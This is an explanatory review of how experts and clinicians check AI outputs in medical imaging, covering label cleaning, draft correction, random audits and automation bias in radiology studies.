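Testing a model on images chosen by active learning can misstate its accuracy on a hospital's patients, because active learning deliberately collects unusual cases. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans are hard, and a model is right on 60% of the hard scans and 98% of the others. Its accuracy on the hospital's patients is 94.2%. If 80% of the scans chosen by active learning are hard, the same model's accuracy on those scans will be 67.6%.

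Weighting can correct this if the team knows how likely each scan was to be chosen. In the example, giving each hard scan a weight of one-eighth and each easy scan a weight of 4.5 brings the result back to 94.2%. But if the software always picks the highest-scoring scans, the others have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

The simplest solution is to pick the test patients at random before the loop begins. The team should also not use their scans to decide when to stop. Ryabtsev and colleagues' procedure repeats until the model performs well enough on the test scans, so each round gives the model another chance to pass by luck. One round was enough in their experiment, but a team that needs several should keep a separate set of scans for the final score.

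### Finding labels that are probably wrong

The same idea works for images that already have labels. Active label cleaning uses a model to decide which existing labels an expert should check again. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank each image by

score = −log₂(probability the model gives to the existing label) − entropy of the model's prediction

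The first term is large when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, and the second lowers the priority of ambiguous images. Suppose three X-rays are all labeled "no pneumonia", and the model gives them a 95%, 55% and 5% probability of pneumonia. Their scores are 4.04, 0.16 and −0.21. The first X-ray's label is probably a mistake that one or two readers can fix. The second X-ray might need many readings to produce a majority, and those readings could instead correct several clear mistakes in other images.

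The team tested this on 26,684 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. They treated radiologists' later readings as correct and built a starting set of labels, mostly derived from reports, of which about 12.7% were wrong. The simulated readers gave varying answers on difficult X-rays, which is more realistic than giving a stored answer every time. At that error rate, random checking finds about one wrong label for every eight images checked. The simplest version of the method needed a third as many new readings as random checking to raise the share of correct labels to 90%. The entropy term made little difference on these X-rays, so the team left it out of that simulation, although it helped on everyday photographs with ten categories.

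BALD was less suitable for cleaning labels. On the photographs, cleaning by either score gave a retrained model almost the same accuracy (68.3% for BALD and 68.4% for the cleaning score), but cleaning by BALD corrected far fewer labels. BALD selects images whose labels would settle a disagreement between candidate models, and many of those images are already labeled correctly.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test set before the training set, because wrong test labels can lead a team to choose the wrong model. In one of their experiments with photographs, 40% of the test labels were wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5% on those labels, while a model with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%. After they relabelled a number of images equal to 20% of the test set, the better model led by 55.9% to 55.3%.

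Using one of the competing models to choose which test labels experts recheck would favour that model, because the experts would see only the labels it disagrees with and miss any errors it shares with the labels. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore advise using a separate model to pick the suspect labels, ideally one trained only on the test images.

Later projects have applied label cleaning to other kinds of image. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) separates probably clean labels from suspect ones, then sends the suspect ones to an expert in batches until a fixed budget runs out. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* selected 24,997 video frames for cleaning, choosing those where its models' predictions differed most from the labels.

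Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits*, worked with electron microscope images of kidney tissue. The deposits are clumps of immune proteins that help pathologists diagnose kidney disease. Five medical students drew boxes around the deposits. Pathologists then relabelled 200 of the 747 training images, starting with 40 picked at random. Software picked the other 160 over four rounds, choosing those where the students' boxes conflicted most with the predictions of two models. In the remaining images, software corrected the simpler mistakes and passed the harder ones to the pathologists.

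The table compares the resulting detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that is higher when a detector finds more deposits with fewer false alarms. Costs are relative to the cost of having pathologists label everything.

| Training labels | Average precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 48.4% | 3.5% |
| Cleaned, all 200 images chosen at random | 64.1% | 31.7% |
| Cleaned, 160 of the 200 images chosen by the software | 67.2% | 26.7% |
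| Pathologists only | 70.1% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from having pathologists and software correct the labels at all. Choosing the images well added about three points and lowered the cost somewhat. The cost estimate is based on a pathologist's work being ten times as expensive as a student's, so a different pay gap would change the saving. The team appears to have split the data by image instead of by patient, which may slightly inflate all the scores.

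The cleaning model will probably miss any mistake it has learned from consistently wrong labels, so experts should also check a random sample of the labels it accepts. They should not know which labels the software has flagged, since a reader who expects a mistake may be more willing to find one. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier blind study in which a radiologist checked suspect labels of enlarged hearts in CheXpert.

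## Experts correcting a model's draft labels

Besides checking existing labels for mistakes, a model can draft new ones for experts to correct. Correcting a draft is usually much faster than labeling an image from scratch, but the expert's answer is no longer independent of the model's.

### From draft to training label

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A deep-learning-based framework for identifying and localizing multiple abnormalities and assessing cardiomegaly*, describe how a hospital in Chongqing built a large chest X-ray collection called CXR-AL14:

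1. Six expert radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality on 8,000 X-rays and settled their disagreements by discussion.
2. The team trained a first model on these boxes.
3. The model drew boxes on a batch of new X-rays.
4. Twelve senior radiologists shared out the batch and corrected the category, size and position of each box.
5. One of the six experts corrected each X-ray again, and consulted another expert when in doubt.
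6. The team added the corrected X-rays to the training set, retrained the model and returned to step 3.

After seven rounds, the collection held 165,988 X-rays and 253,844 boxes. The model's accuracy on a separate test set rose with each round, so the radiologists had less and less to correct.

A more recent project relies much less on people. *Expectation-Maximization as the Engine of Scalable Medical Intelligence* (2025) describes ScaleMAI, a method used to build a collection of 47,315 CT scans with 4,163,720 labelled structures. A model finds and corrects mistakes in the existing outlines, and the team then retrains it on the corrected ones. Experts review only the outlines that this cycle fails to fix, which are fewer than 5% of the total. Reviewing 5% would still mean checking about 208,000 outlines, which would take nearly 3,500 hours at a minute each. Nobody checks the outlines that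 the software accepts.

A person can also prompt the model before it drafts a label. For the Chilean tumour dataset, Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues had residents draw a box around each lesion before MedSAM proposed an outline. With this method, the model can influence where annotators place the edge of a lesion but not whether they notice it. In the Chongqing workflow, the model drew its boxes first, so a radiologist could overlook an abnormality because it had no box.

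### Repairing this image and improving the next draft

A correction improves later drafts only if the software learns from it. Segment Anything, for example, uses each new click to redraw the current outline without changing the model's weights, so the next patient's first draft is no better.

Cellpose 2.0, a 2022 program for outlining cells, retrains on each corrected image before it drafts outlines for the next. Sporring describes a test in which one annotator drew 167 cells by hand with this method and 663 without it for one type of image, and 158 with it and 897 without it for another. The program also started from a model that its developers had already trained on other cells, so the test doesn't show how much of the saving came from the corrections.

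The tool that produces the best labels doesn't always produce the best model. In a 2025 test that Sporring cites, five people outlined organoids, miniature organs grown from cells. They took 0.7 seconds per object with either Cellpose or a version of Segment Anything for microscopy. Labels made with Cellpose were slightly more accurate (0.76 against 0.72), but the model trained with the Segment Anything version was clearly better on new images (0.51 against 0.42).

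### How much time correction saves

RootPainter3D, published in 2022, trains a model while the user corrects its output. One physician used it to outline the heart on 933 CT scans. The last ten scans took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. On 20 scans that the physician outlined both ways, the corrected and manual outlines had a Dice score of 0.952.

XpertLoop, a 2026 project that also retrains on experts' corrections, timed one annotator on each task. Correction took up to 90.3% less time than manual outlining for kidneys and up to 48.2% less for tumours. The model's drafts are probably better for kidneys because kidneys have a fairly regular shape and a clear edge. For tumours, the estimated saving was $5.63 per examination, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09, so correction may not have saved money.

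Three other studies compared manual outlining with correcting a model's drafts. Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, timed outlines of the sphenoid sinus, an air space behind the nose, and of the mastoid air cells behind the ear. *Deep Learning Automation of Kidney, Liver, and Spleen Segmentation* (2022) covers patients with polycystic kidney disease. In the largest comparison, *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), 17 readers outlined chest structures for radiotherapy with and without drafts, at least four weeks apart.

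| Structure | Annotators | By hand | Correcting a draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1 physician, last 10 of 933 scans | 7.0 min | 2.0 min | 71% |
| Sphenoid sinus | 1 expert, same 10 scans both ways | 7.9 min | 1.5 min | 81% |
| Mastoid air cells | A different expert for each method, 7 cases | 8.3 min | 1.1 min | 87% |
| Kidneys, liver and spleen | 3 observers | 33.1 min | 19.3 min | 42% |
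| Chest, for radiotherapy | 7 junior readers | 155.4 min | 31.0 min | 80% |
| Chest, for radiotherapy | 5 senior readers | 95.5 min | 19.1 min | 80% |
| Chest, for radiotherapy | 5 expert readers | 52.1 min | 13.0 min | 75% |

These savings are large and consistent enough that correcting a good model's drafts is almost certainly faster than labeling from scratch. In the radiotherapy study, junior readers with drafts even finished sooner than experts working by hand.

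But these studies measured how fast people finish a label, not whether the same amount of expert time produces a better model. An experiment with RootPainter, the 2022 program on which RootPainter3D is based, tested this on three sets of plant images. Two of the program's developers spent equal time marking only the model's errors while it trained and labelling images fully. The team then compared the trained models' measurements on new images with reference measurements, using R², for which 1 is a perfect fit. Corrections gave an R² of 0.80 (standard error 0.04) and full labelling gave 0.75 (standard error 0.07), which wasn't a significant difference. With only two annotators, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for either method. They also always made the corrections first, so practice may have helped the full labelling.

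### What the timings leave out

The reported time saving often comes from the end of a project, when the model's drafts are best. If the time per heart in the RootPainter3D study had fallen steadily from 421 seconds at the start to 122 at the end, the average would have been about 272 seconds, a saving of 35% instead of 71%. The actual time may have fallen faster, but the average saving was probably smaller than the final one.

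Timings also usually exclude the work of building a good model. Ionescu and colleagues outlined the first 15 cases for each structure by hand. They then recorded 43 training runs for the mastoid model, and after its accuracy fell sharply they had to audit the labels and rebuild the model in stages. Their figure of 1.1 minutes per case includes none of that work. If preparing a model takes 20 hours of expert time and saves five minutes per scan, the team recovers those hours only after 240 scans.

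Reported correction times may also leave out part of the work. The RootPainter3D timings exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more, some of which the physician may have spent thinking. Ionescu and colleagues excluded cases in which the server failed or the model produced no draft, although a hospital would still have to handle those cases.

Some comparisons of annotation time are weak. For *Sliding Window FastEdit* (2023), four annotators (a radiologist, another doctor and two medical students) marked tumours on whole-body PET scans in six to eight minutes per scan. The manual time of up to 60 minutes came from another publication, in which different people outlined different scans. *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* (2025) reports that two radiologists saved about 60% of their time on difficult cases, but the times it gives, 10 to 15 minutes by hand and two to three with a draft,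 imply about 80%. The paper describes the timing study as preliminary.

Tests with conventional simulated users underestimate the work of correction. The RClicks project built a simulated user from 475,544 real clicks, and it needed about 5% to 29% more clicks than a conventional one to reach the same overlap with the reference.

A study with one annotator can't show how much time savings vary between people. Annotators who outline slowly by hand have more time to save, and those who correct drafts fastest may do so because they check the model's work less carefully.

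### Outlines that stay close to the draft

Ionescu and colleagues first tested their models in the usual way, by comparing each draft with the expert's corrected version. When they revised the paper, they added a stricter test in which a neurosurgery resident and a senior ear, nose and throat specialist outlined some of the same scans without seeing the drafts or each other's work. The table gives the average Dice scores.

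| Outlines compared | Mastoid air cells | Sphenoid sinus |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and the experts' corrected versions | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Draft and the experts' outlines from scratch | 0.81 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| The two experts, both correcting the draft | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The two experts, both working from scratch | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The model looked much better when the experts had seen its draft. The two experts also agreed much more on the mastoid when they started from the same draft. A team that measured only the agreement between corrected outlines would conclude that the mastoid is easy to outline, even though the outlines of two experts working alone overlap by only 0.80.

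The volumes also suggest that the experts added back only part of what the sphenoid drafts had missed. The experts' outlines from scratch were larger than the drafts by an average of 2.0 ml for one expert and 2.6 ml for the other, very roughly a quarter of the average sphenoid sinus in the development set (9.4 ml). But the drafts were only about 11% smaller than the corrected outlines, at the median. This comparison is rough because the team corrected drafts on 17 scans but outlined only ten of them from scratch.

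A draft can have this effect even when an expert notices that it differs from their own judgment. On most of the boundary, the model and the experts differed by less than 2 mm, and an expert may decide that such a difference isn't worth fixing. For the mastoid, the model matched each expert as well as the experts matched each other, so many of the accepted edges were within the normal range of disagreement between experts. The sphenoid drafts are a clearer problem, because the experts agreed with each other much better than with the model.

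Retraining can preserve a small error that experts leave uncorrected. Suppose a model draws an edge 2 mm inside where experts would put it, and each new model learns only from the latest labels. If the experts always move the edge halfway to where it belongs, the error halves in each round and is about 0.02 mm after seven rounds. If they stop correcting once the edge is within 1 mm, the error stays at 1 mm in every later round.

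Drift towards the draft may matter little for organs with clear edges. In the polycystic kidney study, average organ volumes were nearly the same with and without drafts, and the three observers' measurements differed less from one another with drafts. But the observers already agreed almost perfectly when working by hand, with a correlation of at least 0.994 for every organ.

Drafts can also bring less experienced doctors closer to the experts. In *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of radiotherapy for cervical cancer, 13 readers drew outlines with and without a model's drafts. With the drafts, the junior readers' overlap with the reference (intersection over union) rose from 0.899 to 0.965. The model alone scored 0.947, so the juniors must have corrected some of its errors. The expert readers scored 0.980 without help, equivalent to a Dice score of 0.99 and far above the 0.80 and 0.91 that Ionescu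 and colleagues' experts reached with each other. Besides the difference in organs, one possible explanation is that the expert readers and the people who drew the reference shared a drawing convention. If so, some of the juniors' improvement would be learning that convention from the drafts.

Fan and colleagues also measured how closely all six experts agreed when they started from the same boxes. The first model drew the boxes on 600 X-rays, and one of the senior radiologists corrected them before the experts received them. The experts' final boxes had an average intersection over union of between 0.698 and 0.968, depending on the abnormality. These figures measure how consistently the experts finished labels that others had started, but not how often they would have found the same abnormalities on unmarked X-rays.

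Experiments on diagnostic advice have found that software suggestions also influence judgements other than outlines. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for example, people's estimates moved towards the software's advice, and moved further under time pressure. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) suggests that outlines may be especially prone to weak scrutiny because the reviewing doctor sees a contour that already looks complete and plausible.

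### Fifty-one students and two sets of labels

To measure whether drafts help, researchers need a set of correct answers, and the result can depend on who supplied them. Baltay and colleagues had 51 Hungarian high-school students label 50 knee X-rays as showing osteoarthritis or not. Each student did this once with a model's help and once without, in random order, 28 days apart.

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which had labelled 25 of the knees healthy (grade 0 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale) and 25 as having osteoarthritis (grades 2 to 4). The researchers left out knees labelled grade 1, the doubtful grade in between. They chose the images so that the model was right on exactly 35 of the 50, missing disease in eight knees and wrongly reporting it in seven. A nearly perfect model would have given the students few chances to disagree with it for good reason.

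In the session with the model, students first ticked the features they saw, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. The software then showed the model's diagnosis, its confidence and a heatmap of the regions that influenced it, and the students gave a final answer.

The students matched the repository's labels 60.4% of the time without the model and 65.3% of the time with it, a significant difference.

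The researchers then had a new panel of one board-certified radiologist and two residents grade the same knees. The panel members worked independently, without seeing the repository's labels or the model's answers, and discussed the images they disagreed on. They placed 23 of the 50 knees in grade 1, which the researchers treated as indeterminate. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the model and 80.8% with it. The difference was not significant in the main analysis, although two secondary tests found a small gain. Because the panel had judged 21 of the 27 knees to be diseased, a student who called every knee diseased would have scored 77.8%.

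The students' first answers show where the apparent benefit came from. The table counts how often they changed an answer after seeing the model's.

| Images and labels used for scoring | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 indeterminate knees, repository labels | 116 | 26 | 90 |
| 27 clear knees, repository labels | 68 | 33 | 35 |
| 27 clear knees, panel labels | 61 | 40 | 21 |

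Of the net gain measured against the repository's labels, 72% came from knees that the panel couldn't classify. The researchers had trained the model on other labels from the same repository, and on borderline knees it moved students towards the repository's answer, which was scored as an improvement.

Relabelling explains only part of the change. On the 27 clear knees, the model's benefit was not significant under the repository's own labels either, so dropping the borderline knees had already removed much of the effect. The researchers therefore also scored all 50 knees by the panel's grades, counting grade 1 first as healthy and then as diseased, and the benefit was not significant in either case.

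The choice of labels also affects how much automation bias a study finds. Students ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from the model in 15.6% of decisions by the repository's labels, but in 7.8% by the panel's labels on the clear knees. The link between personality and accuracy also changed. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the repository's labels, but by the panel's labels the trend was toward higher accuracy.

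The experiment doesn't show which set of labels is closer to the truth. Before discussion, the panel's kappa was 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 for healthy versus diseased. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the repository (1.43 against 1.22). It judged five of the repository's healthy knees to be diseased and none of the diseased ones to be healthy. The repository may have missed early disease, or the panel may have had a lower threshold for calling a knee diseased. Settling this would take evidence beyond these X-rays, such as MRI or follow-up. Imperfect labels also limit the score that can be reached against either set.

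The students aren't a good guide to how clinicians would behave. They had no medical training and started only ten points above chance, so they had more to gain from advice than a radiologist would. A radiologist has a personal threshold for calling a knee arthritic and may resist a draft label that conflicts with it, or may trust a familiar program too readily. Clinicians are also accountable for their mistakes. The effect of the scoring labels should still matter for studies of clinicians, which would also need a set of correct answers.

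### Regions that nobody corrected

Experts may leave a region uncorrected without having approved it. They correct an error only if the software displays the region and they look at it, recognise the error and think it worth marking. Sporring treats these four conditions as separate filters.

Suppose that 10% of the regions in a set of drafts are wrong, and that the four steps succeed 90%, 80%, 80% and 90% of the time. The chance that the expert corrects a wrong region is the product of the four, or 52%. If the expert never changes a correct region, the share of uncorrected regions that are wrong is

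0.10 × 0.48 / (0.10 × 0.48 + 0.90) = 0.05

The expert's silence has halved the error rate, from 10% to 5%.

The corrections don't show the model's original error rate. In this example, the expert would correct about five regions in every 100, although ten are wrong. A team can't calculate the difference from its records, because the software logs the expert's corrections but not which regions the expert examined. The corrected regions are also an unrepresentative sample of the errors, since obvious errors are easier to notice than subtle ones.

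The problem applies to whole images too. CXR-AL14 contains 63,084 X-rays with no boxes. Radiologists looked at each of them, but some may contain a faint nodule that both they and the model missed.

Annotation software can offer separate buttons for "no change needed" and "skip", and save the exact draft the expert saw. These records distinguish regions the expert approved from regions the expert never reached, but clicking "no change needed" doesn't prove that the expert looked carefully.

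### A first read without the draft

If experts answer before seeing the model's draft, it can't influence their initial answer. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype for ophthalmologists that works this way. The doctor examines a photograph of the retina, enters an assessment and, if reporting disease, is asked for the reasons. The software then shows what the model found.

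A first read records the expert's independent opinion but doesn't stop them from abandoning it. The students in Baltay and colleagues' study always gave a first answer. They still changed 59 correct answers to wrong ones and 184 wrong answers to correct ones, judged against the repository's labels. Recording the first answers made it possible to count these changes.

If experts outline every scan before seeing the model's draft, the draft saves no time. A team could instead do this for a random tenth of its scans and measure how much its corrected outlines differ from the independent ones. At the speeds in the sphenoid test, the average would be about 2.2 minutes per scan, still 71% less than outlining everything by hand. A quicker option is to ask the expert to mark where the lesions are before the draft appears. This keeps the draft from influencing the expert's search for lesions, but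 it can still influence how the expert draws their edges.

### Random audits

If experts check a random sample of the model's labels, the error rate in the sample fairly estimates the error rate in the rest. ScaleMAI's expert reviews can't provide such an estimate, because the experts see only the outlines that the software failed to fix. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) uses random audits to decide which labels a model may assign without an expert. Its method, CARED, labels cells on pathology slides by type. It adapts conformal prediction, a technique that turns a model's scores into a list of possible answers long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate.

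The researchers set the target error rate at 10% and audited 10% of the cells:

1. An expert labels a first region of about 500 cells.
2. The model gives every cell in the next region a score for each cell type.
3. For each type, the software sets a cutoff from recently audited cells of that type, so that about 90% of them score above it.
4. Each new cell gets a list of all the types whose cutoff it passes.
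5. The software picks 10% of the cells at random, and an expert labels them.
6. For the remaining cells, the software accepts the label if the list contains only one type. If the list is empty, it uses the type with the highest score. Cells with two or more possible types wait for an expert, who gets the list as a set of candidates.
7. The software compares the audited cells' lists with the expert's labels and adjusts the cutoffs before the next region.

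The adjustment for each cell type is

new level = old level + γ × (expected misses − actual misses)

where the level is the share of audited cells that the cutoff is meant to exclude, and γ sets the size of the change. Suppose the audit finds 20 T cells. At a 10% target, two of their lists should omit "T cell". If five do, and γ is 0.005, the level falls from 0.100 to 0.085. The cutoff drops, the lists get longer, and the software accepts fewer labels for cells of that kind. If the lists miss less often than expected, the level rises and the software accepts more.

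The method does not assume that the next region resembles the last, which matters because the mix of cells can change abruptly across a slide. Its guarantee depends on choosing the cells to audit at random. An automatic label can be wrong only if the cell's list of types omitted the right one, so controlling omissions also limits wrong labels.

On slides of pancreas, lung and ovary tissue with 61,490 to 150,748 cells each, the long-run rate of omissions approached the 10% target for most cell types. Up to 70% of cells in the lung slide needed no expert review. In the pancreas, the software accepted almost none of the hormone-producing endocrine cells, which make up 2% of the slide. The method should behave this way, because the model recognises these cells poorly.

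The 10% limit applies to all unaudited cells, including those waiting for an expert, so the error rate among the automatic labels can be higher than 10%. Suppose that, of 1,000 cells, the expert audits 100, the software labels 700 and 200 wait. The guarantee allows up to 90 errors among the 900 unaudited cells, and all 90 could be among the 700 automatic labels, an error rate of 13%. If the software labelled only 100 cells, 90 of those could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and the error rate for a rare cell type takes longer to settle.

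In most of the tests, the software revealed a stored label derived from each cell's gene activity instead of asking an expert. These labels are good independent evidence of cell type, but they don't include the mistakes a human would make. The one test with human labels used 1,374 cells from a colon slide that a single trained researcher had annotated, and only about 137 of them served as audits. The error rate stayed close to the target.

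An audit must also be blind to measure a draft's errors properly. In the interface that Zhang and colleagues demonstrate, each cell chosen for audit is outlined in the colour of the model's predicted type, and the expert changes the label if it is wrong. An expert who is inclined to accept suggestions will accept some wrong ones. If the audit misses half of the errors, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of about 20%, and the software will go on accepting too many labels. Hiding the model's answer until the expert has responded would fix this and add a few seconds per cell.

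### Test sets labelled from scratch

When a test set is made from corrected drafts, any model errors that the experts left in place count as correct. Ionescu and colleagues' mastoid model scored up to 0.97 against corrected drafts and 0.81 against outlines drawn from scratch, and only the second figure estimates how well the model matches an expert's independent opinion.

Fan and colleagues kept the model's draft labels out of all their test sets. Two of the six experts labelled the test X-rays by hand, and a third settled disagreements. For the 1,540 X-rays collected last, they did this without knowing the model's results. On the main test set, the model reached an F1 of 0.665, while the best of six outside radiologists reached 0.577. The experts who labelled the test images had also helped write the rules for the training labels and had corrected the model's drafts. Part of the model's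 lead may come from having learned these experts' conventions, which the outside radiologists had not.

Labelling a test set from scratch exposes drift in the training labels but doesn't remove it. If the model scores well against corrected drafts and badly against independent outlines, the team still has to find out which wrong edges the experts have been accepting and correct them in the training set. Experts can locate those edges by outlining the same scans both from scratch and by correcting drafts, as Ionescu and colleagues did. Outlining their eight mastoid and ten sphenoid cases by hand would have taken each expert about two and a half hours at the manual speeds in their timing test.

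## Clinicians checking model output in patient care

Once a hospital starts using a model, clinicians check its answers instead of supplying them. How many errors they can catch depends on whether they see the image, and whether they see it before, after or together with the model's answer.

### Four ways of dividing the work

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus discussion decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes three ways to add software to this process. It can replace one of the two radiologists, sort the mammograms by risk before anyone reads them (triage), or show its suggestions on the screen while the radiologist reads. In a fourth arrangement, the software reads unattended and a clinician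 sees only the patients it refers.

| Arrangement | What the clinician does | What the clinician can catch | What is likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | Reads without seeing the software's answer, then discusses disagreements | False alarms, and disease that the software missed | Disease that both missed |
| Triage | Reads high-risk images carefully, and low-risk ones once or not at all | Errors on the images that someone still reads | Disease on images that nobody reads |
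| Suggestion on screen | Reads the image with the software's marks or diagnosis beside it | Marks on normal tissue | Disease without a mark |
| Unattended reading | Examines only the referred patients | False alarms, at the next appointment | Disease in patients sent home |

The first arrangement keeps the radiologists' and the software's opinions separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists didn't see the software's results, and any mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

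A second reader's check is weaker if they can see the first reader's marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the marks of a first reader, which was either another radiologist or a commercial AI system. Counting each breast separately, the first readers missed a cancer in 52 of the 1,760 readings, and the second readers found 20 of these. But the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first readers had marked correctly, so misses fell only from 52 to 45. The second readers also removed 193 of 394 false alarms and added 55 new ones.

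The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues, and their odds of overturning a wrong first answer were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Their correction rate was 19.1% when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and 13.6% when they didn't. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

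When software chooses which images clinicians read, they can't correct its errors on the images nobody opens. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. If radiologists had read only the mammograms that the software ranked as high-risk, their reading workload would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

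Triage may also change how radiologists read the remaining images, because a larger share of them show cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 758 mammograms from routine screening, half of them from women with cancer. The original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. When study radiologists read the same mammograms as one list, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer and cleared 67% of the healthy women. They probably noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for recall, but they were also different people and had no earlier mammograms to compare, which could explain some of the difference.

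The best-known system for reading medical images without a clinician checking the result detects diabetic retinopathy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had retinopathy, the system would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 patients who did not have it. An eye specialist would recognise most of these false positives at the appointment, but nobody would re-examine the 13 missed patients until their next screening or until they noticed a problem with their sight.

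### Wrong suggestions on the screen

Most experiments on automation bias concern the third arrangement, in which the reader sees the software's answer with the image. In the best-known one, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

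The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last two columns are weighted averages that show how overall accuracy would change with the share of wrong suggestions. For the most experienced group, when 5% of suggestions are wrong, the calculation is 0.95 × 82.3 + 0.05 × 45.5 = 80.5.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, 5% of suggestions wrong | Overall, 30% wrong |
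|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80.5% | 71.3% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If wrong suggestions were rare, their overall accuracy would fall by only about two percentage points.

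The study had no unaided arm, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better without the software. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledge this. Whether such a tool is worth using depends on the radiologists' unaided accuracy. With the software, the very experienced group's accuracy is 82.3 − 36.8w percent, where w is the fraction of suggestions that are wrong. If those five radiologists would have rated 78% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the tool would help them as long as fewer than about 12% of its suggestions were wrong. If they would have rated 81% correctly, the limit would be about 3.5%.

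Sánchez gives three further reasons not to apply the percentages directly to hospitals. The software was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The weighted averages also assume that readers respond to a wrong suggestion the same way however rare such suggestions are. Radiologists shown 12 errors in 40 images may become suspicious, while those who use a tool that is nearly always right may stop looking for errors. The 45.5% could therefore be too low or too high for everyday work.

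Experiments that also test clinicians without the model give a more balanced picture. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial program and 20 brain scans, ten of which had at least one false mark. Nine radiologists (three inexperienced, three moderately experienced and three very experienced) read every scan with and without the program, at least four weeks apart.

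At the places the program wrongly marked, the inexperienced readers were sure there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without its help and in only 7 of 30 with it. For the moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, not a significant change, and for the very experienced it stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers also recommended follow-up MRI for 21 of these false findings with the program and nine without it.

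The same readers gained most from the program's correct marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the program and all of them with it, while the other two groups found at least 94% without it. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, with decreases in every group. The program kept trainees from missing aneurysms but also led to unnecessary follow-up.

Half the scans in this experiment had a false mark, which may not exaggerate what radiologists see in practice. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If a program found 90% of aneurysms and marked 10% of healthy scans, it would mark 116 of every 1,000 scans, but only 18 of those would show an aneurysm, so radiologists checking for a rare disease like this would spend most of their checking time on false marks.

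Disease that the software leaves unmarked is harder to catch because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 mammography examinations with and without AI. For cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also spent less time looking at these cases. The examinations were deliberately chosen to include many AI errors, so the drop may be different in ordinary screening.

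### Saving the result or outlining the finding

Small details of how a hospital displays and stores an AI result may affect how readers respond to it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. The radiologists had no AI in the first session, but in the others they saw a result, "normal" or "abnormal", which the researchers had made up and which was wrong for 12 X-rays. The researchers told them either that the hospital would save the AI result in the patient's file or that it would not. In the last session, a box also outlined each suspicious region.

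| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result saved, no outline | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result not saved, no outline | 26.7% | 80.5% |
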